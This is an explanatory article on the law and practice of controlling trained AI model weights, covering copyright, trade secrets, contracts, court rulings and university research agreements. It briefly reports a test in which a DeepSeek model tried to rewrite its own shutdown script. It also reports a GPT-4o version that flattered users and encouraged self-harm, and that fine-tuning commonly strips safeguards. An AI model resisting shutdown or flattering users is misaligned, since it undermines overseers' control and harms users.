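# Who controls trained AI model weights when funders, institutions and developers disagree

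## What model weights are and what control over them means

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights, the comparatively small amount of code needed to run them, and enough computing power can use the model. Making a set of weights usually takes several parties. One pays, another employs the researchers, others supply the data or rent out the computers, and a new owner may later buy the company. The weights are stored in a file, and these parties may disagree over who controls it, meaning who may use, copy, publish or destroy it.

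### How training produces the file

A language model takes in text as numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and outputs a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. The training software runs a passage of text through the model, compares the prediction with the word that actually followed, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and adjusts it a small step in that direction. After trillions of words, the weights hold what the model needs to write grammatical English, recall facts or produce computer code, though in a form nobody can simply read. No engineer chooses the individual values, which complicates their legal protection.

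In the next stage, post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Many of a model's safeguards come from this stage, such as its tendency to refuse help with a weapon. So does a growing share of its ability, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In a case from October 2026, the French company Mistral previewed a model called Large 4, gave it three more weeks of reinforcement learning and then published the weights. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the model's score on a test of programming work rose from 28% to 41% in those three weeks.

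Training an existing model further, known as fine-tuning, produces a new set of weights. Developers also save snapshots of the weights during training. "The model" in a contract can therefore mean one set of weights or dozens, and a party with a right to the March version may have no right to a much better April version.

Nearly all the money is spent before the finished file exists. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of training frontier models, the most capable of their time. For models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, specialised chips and staff were the largest items, at tens of millions of dollars each. Other server parts made up 15–22% of the cost, the network between the machines 9–13%, and energy only 2–6%. The cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and on that trend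 the biggest would pass a billion dollars by 2027. The dollar figures are out of date because newer models have long overtaken the ones in the study. The breakdown still helps explain why so many parties feel entitled to a say, since the people, the chips and the machines around them often come from different places.

After a training run, the chips are used for other work and the staff keep their know-how, but the product of the run is in the weights. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* describes them as the largest single capital investment in a model, and the source code as often unremarkable. A competitor who gets the weights can skip the training that it would still have to pay for if it had only the code.

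That value declines quickly, however. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best freely downloadable models about four months behind the best closed ones. If a company spends two years in court to win a frontier model's weights, free models may have surpassed that model long before the case ends.

### How large the file is

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, was the largest such model at the time, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K3* (2026) gives 2.8 trillion weights (also called parameters) in a 4-bit format. Four bits are half a byte, so the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes.

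2.8 trillion parameters × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* on the day of release that the actual download is 1.56 terabytes. Part of the difference comes from the format, which needs one extra byte for every 32 weights and brings the total to about 1.49 terabytes. Moonshot probably also left some parts of the model at higher precision. The whole model fits on a pocket-sized two-terabyte drive and takes about three and a half hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second.

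Running a model is harder than carrying a copy of its weights. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one piece of text, but the set changes each time, so in normal use all of its parameters have to be held in fast memory spread over several costly chips. One large server is enough for this, without the data centre that trained the model. Mistral's compressed version of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, runs on four Nvidia chips. People who don't own such machines can rent them by the hour.

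### Why a copy is hard to control

Copying model weights produces an exact duplicate and leaves the original unchanged. A contractor who returns a model at the end of a project may therefore still have a copy, and the returned files would look the same to the developer either way.

A developer also can't recall a copy of the weights once someone else has it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it offered only as a service, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because the copies were on other people's machines. *Frontier Open-Weight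 AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but can't reverse that decision. Even when only one business partner has a copy, getting it back depends on the partner's honesty or on a court that can find every duplicate.

The model also runs without its developer's involvement. On the day Moonshot published Kimi K3, Willison found seven providers already selling access to it through one online marketplace, most of them at Moonshot's own price. A developer can't see what happens on other people's machines or switch the model off there.

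As a safeguard, many developers run filters on their own servers that check what goes into a model and what comes out. These filters are not part of the weights file, so someone who downloads the weights gets the model without them. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a test of a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek by Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety. In this single test of one model, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's filters on and 40% of the time without them.

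Safeguards trained into the weights are copied with them, but fine-tuning can remove them at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that technical defences can at best make this more laborious. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens safeguards by accident. They add that the largest models take so much computing power and skill to run and fine-tune that the danger of deliberate misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors. That is a fair caveat, but the other side in a commercial dispute is often well resourced.

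### Five powers over a model

"Control" covers at least five different powers, and the same party need not have them all.

Someone with the power to run a model can feed it inputs and get outputs on machines they choose. A customer who pays for access over the internet has less power, since the provider can raise the price, change the model or close the account. The power to change a model covers fine-tuning, compression and conversion to other formats. For instance, NVIDIA (2026) published a converted version of Kimi K3 less than three weeks after the original came out.

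Passing a model on means giving a copy to a chosen recipient, such as a subsidiary, a contractor or a buyer, while releasing it means giving it to everyone. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes a gradient from models nobody outside the developer can use to public downloads on various terms. Unlike a private handover, a public release by any one party in practice ends every other party's power to keep the model exclusive. But release doesn't give others the means to make the model again. None of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with the full recipe for the training data.

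Even within one company, different rules can apply to different powers over a model. Under a policy from December 2026, DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model as a service and whether to publish its weights. Before publishing the weights, it must test the model without the filters that run on its servers, because outsiders could run it without them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

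The last power is deletion. Anyone who holds a copy of the weights can delete it, but eliminating the model requires deleting every copy, including backups and any that a former partner has kept. After a public release, nobody can do that. Public release and deletion of the last copy are also the two acts that no court can later reverse. Although a court can order a company to stop running a model or to start paying for it, it can't recover every copy the public has downloaded, and replacing deleted weights would require someone to pay for the training again.

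### Title, licence and custody

A party can get these powers through title, a licence or custody. Title is legal ownership of whatever rights the law recognises in the weights, though the extent of those rights is unsettled. A licence is permission to use the weights on stated terms without owning them, and it is exclusive if no one else may be given the same permission. Custody means having a usable copy, whoever owns it, so an encrypted file without the key doesn't count.

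Custody of model weights gives a party the practical ability to use them, which often differs from its legal rights under title or licence. Everyone who has downloaded Kimi K3 has custody of it, subject to Moonshot's licence. Willison explains that under this licence, a business that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months. DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, a short software licence that permits almost anything. Neither licence technically prevents anyone from breaking its terms. A large hosting company that ignored Moonshot's terms would risk a lawsuit, but its copy would keep working in the meantime.

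Terms can also accumulate as weights are redistributed. Users of NVIDIA's converted Kimi K3 are subject to both NVIDIA's agreement and the Kimi K3 licence. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times in several countries, which makes it hard to establish who is accountable for the result.

Several kinds of parties can have claims of this kind. Funders pay for a model and expect something in return, perhaps a licence or a public release. Host institutions, such as universities, employ the researchers and often claim title to their work. Developers are the companies or teams that train the model, and they normally have custody of the weights from the start. Suppliers of data may have attached conditions to its use, and suppliers of computing power may have the weights on their own disks. Investors sometimes negotiate a licence in addition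 to their shares. Governments pay for models and buy access to them, but unlike the other parties they can also compel others to comply. If a developer fails, its creditors want the proceeds from selling the weights, and buyers want the weights free of anyone else's claims.

Different parties can hold different powers over the same weights, as in this hypothetical case. A university lab trains a model that reads medical scans, with sponsorship from a device maker and computers rented from a cloud host. The contract gives the university title to the weights and the sponsor an exclusive licence to run and fine-tune the model in commercial products. The lab may use the model for research, and nobody may publish the weights unless the university and the sponsor both agree. The only copy is stored unencrypted in the lab's account on the host's machines, so the lab and the host both have custody.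 The sponsor has not yet obtained its own copy. The host's terms allow it to delete an account if bills go unpaid for sixty days.

Then the sponsor and the lab fall out, the sponsor stops paying, and the lab falls behind on its payments to the host. The sponsor, which funded the model, has the right to run and change it in its products but can't, because it has no copy. The lab is technically able to do anything with the file but may use it only for research. It can't lawfully release the model or pass it to a rival device maker, although any researcher with the account password could publish it in an afternoon. The host has neither title to the model nor a licence to use it, but on the sixtieth day it may delete the file, leaving the university with title to a model that no longer exists.

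If the sponsor had collected its copy in the first week, the same unpaid bill would not have harmed it. The university would still have held title to the model, but only the sponsor could have run it.

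## What the law recognises as owned in trained weights

The university in that example had title under its contract with the sponsor. A contract can settle ownership between the two parties, but against outsiders the owner has only the rights the law grants, and the law grants few in trained weights. The core US intellectual property statutes don't define "model weights". Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide by lawyers at the firm Sidley Austin, covers the rights in each part of a model separately. Copyright protects the code and patents protect some of the methods, which leaves trade secrecy and contract for the weights.

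### Copyright and the missing author

Copyright would be the most useful right to have. An owner can enforce it against strangers, and it survives publication, so a developer could post its weights for anyone to download and still sue people who ignored its conditions.

US copyright requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court refused protection for a picture that, according to the applicant, a machine had made on its own. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*. That dispute was about a model's output, but Chambers applies the same reasoning to weights, which are unlikely to qualify because a training process produces them and nobody writes them. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) adds that even if weights do have a human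 author, they are probably functional, and copyright protects expression, leaving functional elements to patent law. As of mid-2026, no US court had squarely held that copyright protects model weights.

The best argument for treating developers as authors of the weights comes from photography. A camera records a scene mechanically, yet in *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884) the US Supreme Court accepted a photographer as an author because he had chosen the pose, costume and light. Developers also select and mix the data, design the network and decide which answers to reward. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats it as an open question whether such choices are enough for authorship.

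The comparison is not very convincing, because Sarony could see roughly what picture his choices would produce, whereas nobody who picks a dataset can foresee the value of a single weight. People who write long, detailed prompts are closer to Sarony's position, but the US Copyright Office doesn't regard even them as authors, because the model determines too much of the expression. Staff who write example answers by hand for post-training have a better claim, but only to the examples.

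Under another theory, copyright would protect weights, but the developer would own only part of that copyright, or none. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* suggests that weights may be a compressed copy of the training data, or of a new work derived from it. In the first case, the copyright belongs to whoever wrote the data. In the second, under US law, the developer would own only what humans had newly added, and might need the original authors' permission to use those additions commercially.

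When a computer-generated work has no human author, British statute treats the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation as its author. US law has no such rule. English courts have yet to decide whether the rule covers weights. If it does, a funder who paid for the training and a laboratory that ran it could each claim to have made the arrangements.

### Patents and the European database right

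A patent covers an invention, such as a new way to train a network or run it cheaply. Its owner can stop others from using the invention for up to twenty years, even if they came up with it independently. A patent doesn't cover the weights themselves. Chambers explains, citing the appeals court ruling in *Digitech v. Electronics for Imaging*, that bare numerical values fall outside the categories that US law allows to be patented. A developer also can't patent the use of standard machine learning in a new field without improving the technique itself.

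Patent applicants must also explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to carry it out. The US patent office's appeal board rejected one AI application that disclosed neither the algorithm nor how the system produced its scores. It allowed another that described the type of model, its training inputs and outputs, and the training method. A developer therefore has to decide which parts of its process to publish and which to keep secret.

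If running a model uses a patented method, the patent's owner may be able to stop someone who has the weights file from using it, even without any right to the file itself. But the patent gives its owner no claim against a rival that gets equally good weights by another method.

The European Union (EU) also has a database right, which may well protect a training dataset but probably not the model trained on it. The right doesn't require a creative author. For fifteen years, someone who has invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting a database's contents can stop others from extracting a substantial part of it. However, the EU's database directive defines a database as a collection of independent items that users can look up individually, and a single weight means nothing without the others. The EU's Court of Justice also held in 2004, in a case about lists of horse races,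 that money spent on creating data doesn't count, as opposed to money spent on collecting existing data. The money spent on a training run goes towards creating the weights. The US has no equivalent right.

### Trade secrets last as long as the secrecy

Trade secret law fits weights much better, because it protects information whether or not a human wrote it. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act and most state laws, the information must have independent economic value because other people don't generally know it and can't readily find it out, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

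The weights of a closed frontier model easily meet the first part. The second depends on what the owner did to protect them. Chambers lists measures such as encryption, tiered access, monitoring for unauthorised copying, procedures for staff who join and leave, and confidentiality agreements. Judges assess these measures in context, often years later, from whatever records survive. The laboratory in the earlier example kept one unencrypted copy behind a password that any of its researchers could use, and it would struggle to show that this was reasonable.

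Trade secret protection needs no registration and has no fixed end date, but publication ends it at once. When anyone can download the weights, they are generally known and no longer have value from secrecy, so they fail the first half of the test. Moonshot has no trade secret in the published weights of Kimi K3, though it may still have one in its training data and methods. Theft can also end protection, because courts have treated wide circulation online as the end of a secret even where the first posting was unlawful. The thief is liable, and so is anyone who takes the file knowing where it came from, but the owner may be left with a claim for damages against a thief who has no money.

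Trade secrecy also doesn't stop rivals from developing the same thing independently or reverse engineering it. The Leaflet points out that outsiders can observe a model's behaviour through its online interface and, with enough effort, partly reproduce it in their own system. Copyright doesn't prevent this either, at least in Europe. In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), the Court of Justice held that what a program does is not protected expression, and that a lawful user may study how it works. Developers ban this kind of imitation in their terms of service, but only their customers have accepted those terms. Trade-secret suits are more useful against people who had access to the weights file, especially former staff.

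### Contract binds the people who signed

Because property rights in weights are this weak, control depends mostly on contracts. A contract can settle who gets a copy, who may fine-tune it, whether anyone may publish it, and what happens to it when the arrangement ends. It should also define "the model", since no statute does. Chambers advises parties to training-data licences to name the models they mean, including fine-tuned versions, successors and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate a larger one).

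A contract binds only the parties to it. Suppose a developer licenses weights to a hospital and forbids it to pass them on. An employee posts the file online, and a stranger downloads it and starts a business with it. The developer can sue the hospital for breach of contract. The stranger promised nothing, so the developer needs a property right against that person, and it has only a doubtful copyright and a trade secret that the posting may have ended. The developer might have a claim under tort law, which covers civil wrongs outside contract, if the stranger had knowingly persuaded the hospital to break its promise, but an ordinary downloader hasn't done that.

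Open-weight licences have the same weakness. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* explains that US courts will treat some breaches of a software licence as copyright infringement, and have done so for open-source software. They can do this because the user had no right to copy the program except on the licence's conditions. If there is no copyright in the weights, nobody needs permission to copy them. Moonshot's demand that large hosting businesses make a separate agreement would then bind only those that had accepted the licence, and Moonshot would have to prove its loss. For a registered copyright, by contrast, a US court can award up to $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed without proof of loss.

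In practice, possession matters more for weights than for a song or a patented drug. A party that has a copy of the weights and has made no promises about it can do nearly anything with it. The kind of right that covers the weights also matters if a developer goes bankrupt, because US bankruptcy law has its own definition of intellectual property.

### Joint creators who agreed nothing

Research partners sometimes train a model together before drafting a contract. Default legal rules then apply, and these differ sharply between types of rights.

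Under US copyright law, joint authors own equal, undivided shares of the work unless they agree otherwise. Each may use the work and grant non-exclusive licences without asking the others, but must share the profits from licensing. All of them must consent to an exclusive licence. In Britain, a co-owner needs the others' consent even for a non-exclusive licence. A joint author in the US generally must contribute expression that copyright could protect on its own, and all of the authors must have intended to create the work jointly. A funder or cloud host contributes money or machines, so it doesn't qualify.

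The US trade-secret statutes have no such rule for co-owners. They make people liable for acquiring a secret by improper means, or for using or disclosing it in breach of a duty. A partner who helped train the weights acquired them properly, so the other partner would have to persuade a court that the project's circumstances implied a duty of confidence. The statutes don't require equal shares or a division of profits, and they don't expressly entitle a partner who lacks a copy of the weights to demand one.

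Suppose two laboratories train a model together without agreeing any terms, then fall out. The first gives a drug company a copy of the weights for $2 million. If US copyright covered the weights, the first laboratory could grant a non-exclusive licence like this, but it would owe the second $1 million, even if the first had paid for nine-tenths of the computing. Under trade-secret law, the second laboratory may get nothing unless it can prove the implied duty.

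Copyright and trade secrecy differ even more when one owner publishes. A partner who posts secret weights online ends the secret for both partners, whereas a co-author who posts a copyrighted work leaves the other's copyright intact. Carelessness can also end the secret, because a partner who leaves the file unprotected weakens the other's claim to have kept it secret. Trade secrecy is the right that most plausibly covers weights, so partners without a contract have the less generous and less certain of the two sets of rules.

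### Other people's works inside the weights

People who had no part in making a model can also claim some control over it if its weights contain copies of their work. Courts in Munich and London reached opposite conclusions on whether weights contain such copies within a week of each other in November 2025.

In the Munich case, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. On 11 November, the Munich Regional Court ruled that the models behind ChatGPT had memorised the lyrics. As Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, the court treated the memorisation itself as copying, separate from any later output. An exception in EU law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. The court accepted that this exception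 covered preparing the training data, but not training the model.

According to HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on any infrastructure in Germany. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests filters, licences or retraining as ways to comply. A filter can keep lyrics out of the answers but doesn't remove them from the weights, so on the court's reasoning it would deal with only half of the order. OpenAI appealed, and the appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

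The same court went further on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against the American music generator Suno. GEMA had given Suno the lyrics, title and style of six well-known songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", with no instructions about the melody. It took between four and 176 attempts per song to get recordings that closely resembled the originals. SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) reports the court's finding that two versions of Suno's model reproducibly contained the songs, and that Suno, not its users, was responsible for the outputs. The court also applied US law to the training, which took place in America, and rejected Suno's defence of fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. The ruling isn't final, but *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies?* notes that GEMA can provisionally enforce parts of it if it puts up security. It also notes that the judges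 expressly said not every model memorises its training data.

The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain, and its database-right claim fell away too, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. Getty's remaining claim was that Stability had brought an "infringing copy", the model itself, into the country. The High Court rejected this claim on 4 November 2025. Mills & Reeve explain that an intangible thing such as a model can be an infringing copy, but only if it stores an actual copy of a work. The judge found that "the model weights are not themselves an infringing copy", in a passage quoted by the legal newsletter IRIS, and described them as the product of patterns learned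 in training.

Tobitt (2025) reports that the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal because the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software in general. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* covered the 2026 Court of Appeal hearing, and Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending.

The two courts had different evidence. Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* points out that GEMA could show simple prompts producing near-identical lyrics, while Getty offered nothing comparable. Some models memorise some works and not others, so both courts could be right about the facts of their own cases. But they disagree about the law. The London judge required a stored copy, while the Munich court found it enough that the work could be extracted from the model.

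The Munich approach has critics. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* argues that the ordinary copies are made when developers collect and prepare the data, which it treats as separate from the trained model. Okoń, in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, questions whether a probabilistic encoding that nobody can perceive is a reproduction. *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies?* questions whether one match in dozens or hundreds of attempts proves that a song is fixed in the weights. This last objection seems the weakest. Suno didn't dispute that it had trained on the songs, and a tune that appears when the prompt contains no notes is unlikely to be a coincidence, even on the 176th attempt. It is harder to decide whether information stored in that way amounts to a "copy", and more testing won't settle the question because it is a legal choice.

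Europe may not have a definitive answer for some time. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the Court of Justice, gave an opinion in that court's first case about generative AI, a Hungarian publisher's claim against Google. He recommended declaring the questions about training inadmissible, partly because there was no proof that Google had trained on the publisher's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Abogado General Szpunar*, 2026). He added that the data-mining exception usually covers training if the developer had lawful access to the material (Cornelißen, *EuGH-Gutachten*, 2026). If the judges follow his recommendation, they won't have to decide whether weights can contain copies. US courts haven't resolved the point either.

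The outcome of Getty's case matters most to anyone who keeps a copy of the model in Britain. If Getty wins, Taylor Wessing (2026) expects the consequences to fall on the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion, because only those weights enter Britain. The version that people use through a website runs on servers abroad and would presumably be unaffected. A developer could then keep serving British customers from overseas, while a British company with its own copy of the same weights would risk a lawsuit.

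### Orders to destroy a model

An outsider with a strong enough claim can ask for the model itself to be destroyed. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has obtained such orders several times. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, whose photo-storage app had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the resulting models and algorithms as well as photos it should not have kept. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted a similar order in 2022 over a diet app that had collected children's data without their parents' permission. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted one in 2023 over a system meant to spot shoplifters by their faces. The reasoning is that a company that deletes only the data keeps what it gained from using it. All three cases ended in settlements and concerned specialised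 systems, so they don't show whether a judge would impose the remedy on a developer who fought it.

Copyright offers another route. A US court may order the destruction of infringing copies and of items used to reproduce them, and a claimant could argue that weights are either. In its 2023 suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, The New York Times sought the destruction of GPT models that incorporate its articles. Chambers calls orders to delete or retrain a model exceptional and, in copyright cases, largely untested.

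As of December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ordered anyone to destroy a large general-purpose model. SKW Schwarz's account of the Suno judgment lists an injunction, disclosure of past use, liability for damages and a newspaper notice at Suno's expense, but does not mention destruction. In the American authors' case against Anthropic, the judge held that training on purchased books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic settled for about $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 per book for about 482,000 books, and kept its models.

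Judges have good reasons to hesitate before ordering a model destroyed. To get an injunction, a US claimant must show harm that money can't repair, and the court also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. Destroying a model over six songs would wipe out the value of everything else in it and hurt funders and licensees who had done nothing wrong. During a lawsuit, parties have to preserve relevant evidence, which can include training snapshots that engineers would normally overwrite, and a court can penalise a developer that deletes them.

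A deletion order binds only the defendant and those acting together with it, so it may not cover a licensee or former partner with its own copy. In the Rite Aid case, the FTC addressed this by requiring the company to instruct third parties to delete what they had received.

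## Models made with company money, university staff and outside data

Courts rarely order anyone to destroy a model. Control more often depends on a contract the parties signed before training began. One common type is the sponsored research agreement, in which a company pays a university to carry out a project. The university employs the researchers, the company often supplies the data, and both may expect to control the resulting model.

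### How a sponsored research agreement divides the results

These agreements usually sort intellectual property (IP) into background IP, which each party had before the project or made outside it, and foreground IP, which the project produces. Carnegie Mellon University's *Terms Sheet*, which sets out the university's usual terms for companies, leaves background IP with its original owner and assigns foreground IP to whichever party developed it, or to both if they developed it together.

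A company that pays for an entire project doesn't own what the university's staff make. At first it gets only a licence to evaluate the results internally. When the university reports a new result, the company has 180 days to say whether it wants to negotiate a commercial licence, and the university negotiates with nobody else during that time. The price is normally the market value when the parties sign the licence. They can agree the price of a non-exclusive licence in advance, even at zero, but the university can't do this for an exclusive licence because it uses tax-exempt bonds. A sponsor may therefore have to pay much more to keep a successful result from competitors.

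Either party may use jointly owned results without the other's consent and without sharing the proceeds. This rule replaces the US copyright default, under which co-owners share licensing profits. With a jointly trained model, the university could earn money from the weights while the company tried to sell the same model.

The company also gets 30 days to review papers before publication, so that it can identify confidential information or inventions worth patenting. It can ask for up to 60 more days to file patent applications. Student theses are exempt from both. The review right and the duty to keep marked information confidential both end two years after the agreement does. Two years may be too short for a company that lends a laboratory its confidential weights, because they are a trade secret only while they stay secret.

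The University of Southern California's *Intellectual Property Policy* (2026), in force since 1 March 2026, follows a similar pattern. The university usually owns what a sponsored project produces. Sponsors often get a free licence for internal research, a time-limited exclusive option, or both. The university may delay a paper to protect a patent or a sponsor's data, but it generally won't let a sponsor stop publication. These terms also bind students on the project, whether or not the university pays them. Researchers still share in licence income. From each million dollars left after expenses, the university would take a 15% fee and give the creators 40% of the rest, or $340,000.

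Neither Carnegie Mellon's terms nor the Southern California policy mentions trained models or weights. Carnegie Mellon's terms don't mention AI. The Southern California policy has a section on AI, but it covers works that people create using AI tools. Weights could still come under the policy's broad definition of intellectual property, which includes data, know-how and trade secrets, but they fit poorly within its definition of a copyrightable work, which requires human authorship. The university's standard licence for sharing software and datasets relies on a copyright notice, so it may do little to restrain a stranger who downloads weights.

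Even with the usual categories, a sponsor and a university can disagree about what the sponsor has bought. Suppose the university brings a language model it trained earlier, and the project fine-tunes it on the sponsor's customer records. The earlier model is background IP and the new weights are foreground IP, but most of what the new model can do comes from the old one. A licence to the foreground IP alone might not let the sponsor use the new weights. Carnegie Mellon would negotiate the background licence separately, at market value, and only if the IP was available.

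Carnegie Mellon's terms divide results according to who developed them, but don't specify whether supplying data counts as development. If university researchers wrote the code and ran the training, they arguably developed the weights alone, even if the sponsor supplied all the training data. The sponsor would then have to buy commercial rights to a model of its own customers' behaviour. Few companies with valuable data would accept that, and some start negotiations by claiming ownership of all the results.

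### A contract template that follows the data

Bergemann, Ghili and Mekel-Bobrov (2026), in *Position*, describe a university team that wanted, in spring 2024, to train an AI negotiator on millions of real bargaining transcripts from a large online marketplace. In its first draft of the agreement, the company claimed "all results, reports, analytical models, inventions, software or methodologies" from the project, which would have included the researchers' code and any publication. Lawyers exchanged dozens of versions over several months, until the researchers joined in and proposed their own wording.

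The authors, two from Yale and one from eBay, now offer the resulting approach as a standard template called PBOS, for "Protect-the-Business / Open-Source-the-Science". The company owns any model trained on its proprietary data, and anything that data has not influenced is open science. The authors call this dividing line a "pre/post-training boundary". The name is confusing because AI developers normally use "post-training" for the later stages of making a model, while under PBOS even a fully trained model can count as "pre-training" science if it learned only from public data.

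One of the template's three main provisions defines "The Science", which the university owns. In the marketplace contract, The Science covered equations, model architectures (the designs of the networks), descriptions of algorithms, and illustrations containing no company data. It also covered untrained models and models trained only on public data or on simulations made with publicly available tools.

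Another provision protects the company by giving it exclusive commercial ownership of any model trained on its data, whoever designed the model. The university gets a narrow research licence to run and evaluate the model and publish the findings, but may not deploy, distribute or sell it. The remaining provision commits the university to release its architectures, training code, benchmarks and paper under a permissive licence, so the company can use them for free. Bergemann and colleagues argue that this also removes a business risk, because researchers who have given away their methods have no reason left to commercialise them.

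Training on the company's data takes place on the company's machines, and the weights stay there unless the research licence allows otherwise. Before publication, the company has 30 days to check the figures and tables for proprietary information. It may ask for a delay of up to 90 days if the work contains something patentable. It can't block a paper by calling the science confidential, because it agreed in the contract that the science isn't.

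For a model that university staff train on a company's data, the template reverses the usual answer on ownership:

| | Carnegie Mellon University | University of Southern California | Bergemann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely owner of the weights | University, if its staff alone developed them | University | Company |
| What the other party gets | Evaluation licence and 180-day option | Often a research licence, an option, or both | Licence to evaluate the model and publish findings |
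| Company's review of papers | 30 days | No fixed period | 30 days |
| Further delay for patents | Up to 60 days | No fixed period | Up to 90 days |

The same rule applies to fine-tuning. If a project starts from a public model, the original weights stay open and the fine-tuned weights belong to the company, regardless of how much work went into each. If a university spent a year training a model on public text and an afternoon fine-tuning it on the company's transcripts, the company would own the fine-tuned weights outright, and the university would still have the earlier ones.

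This rule makes sense because trained weights can reveal whether a particular record was in the training data, and attackers can sometimes reconstruct whole examples. It is also easier to check which data went into a model than to decide which party contributed most to it. Academics who want to publish need to run the model, but they don't necessarily need to own it.

The evidence for the template is thin because it comes from one negotiation in which the researchers took part. Bergemann and colleagues also infer that the science alone gives no competitive advantage, because DeepMind, Google and OpenAI published the designs of AlphaGo, PaLM and GPT-3 but kept the weights. But OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld the model's architecture and training method, partly because of competition. A company with similar worries might accept the template's protection for its weights but refuse the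 open release of everything else.

The boundary is also less clear than the paper suggests. If two companies supply data for one model, both could claim exclusive ownership under the same rule. If researchers train a second model on text generated by the first, the second may pick up patterns from the company's transcripts without being trained on them directly. The contract would have to address both cases explicitly.

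Giving the data owner exclusive control has drawbacks too. Other researchers get the code but not the data or the weights, so they can't fully check the published results. The university also has no say in how the company uses the model. If its researchers discovered that the negotiating model makes false claims to buyers, they could publish the finding after the review period, but none of the three provisions would let them make the company fix or withdraw the model.

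Open release can be risky as well. A biology model trained only on public data would count as science that the university must be free to release, even if it could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Bergemann and colleagues don't name anyone at the university or the company who may object to a release or deployment on safety grounds. This is a serious gap in a proposed default contract, but it is easy to fill. The parties could name a person or committee, set a deadline for objections, and state whether an objection stops the release or only delays it.

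### Stable Diffusion 1.5

The partners behind Stable Diffusion, the image generator in Getty's London case, also had a dispute over it, and they had never published any agreement on who could release it. The model grew out of research by CompVis, a group at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich that was previously at Heidelberg. Robin Rombach of CompVis and Patrick Esser of the company Runway helped write the paper behind it. CompVis published an early model in December 2021.

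The London judgment discussed earlier, the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), describes what happened next. Rombach reached an agreement with Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, and Stability gave Rombach and a colleague access to computers it used through Amazon's cloud service. CompVis trained Stable Diffusion on them and published versions 1.1 to 1.4 on its own web pages in August 2022. It thanked Stability for "a generous compute donation". The licence was permissive apart from a ban on certain harmful uses, and it named the copyright owners as "Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser and contributors".

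Stability had described the model differently in June 2022, when Mostaque asked a potential backer to support "our cutting edge open image model". Shortly before the launch, an engineer at Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, suggested giving the academic model and Stability's commercial service different names. The engineer warned that it might otherwise be hard to separate the two if someone used the open model to generate "horrible things". The partners kept the shared name.

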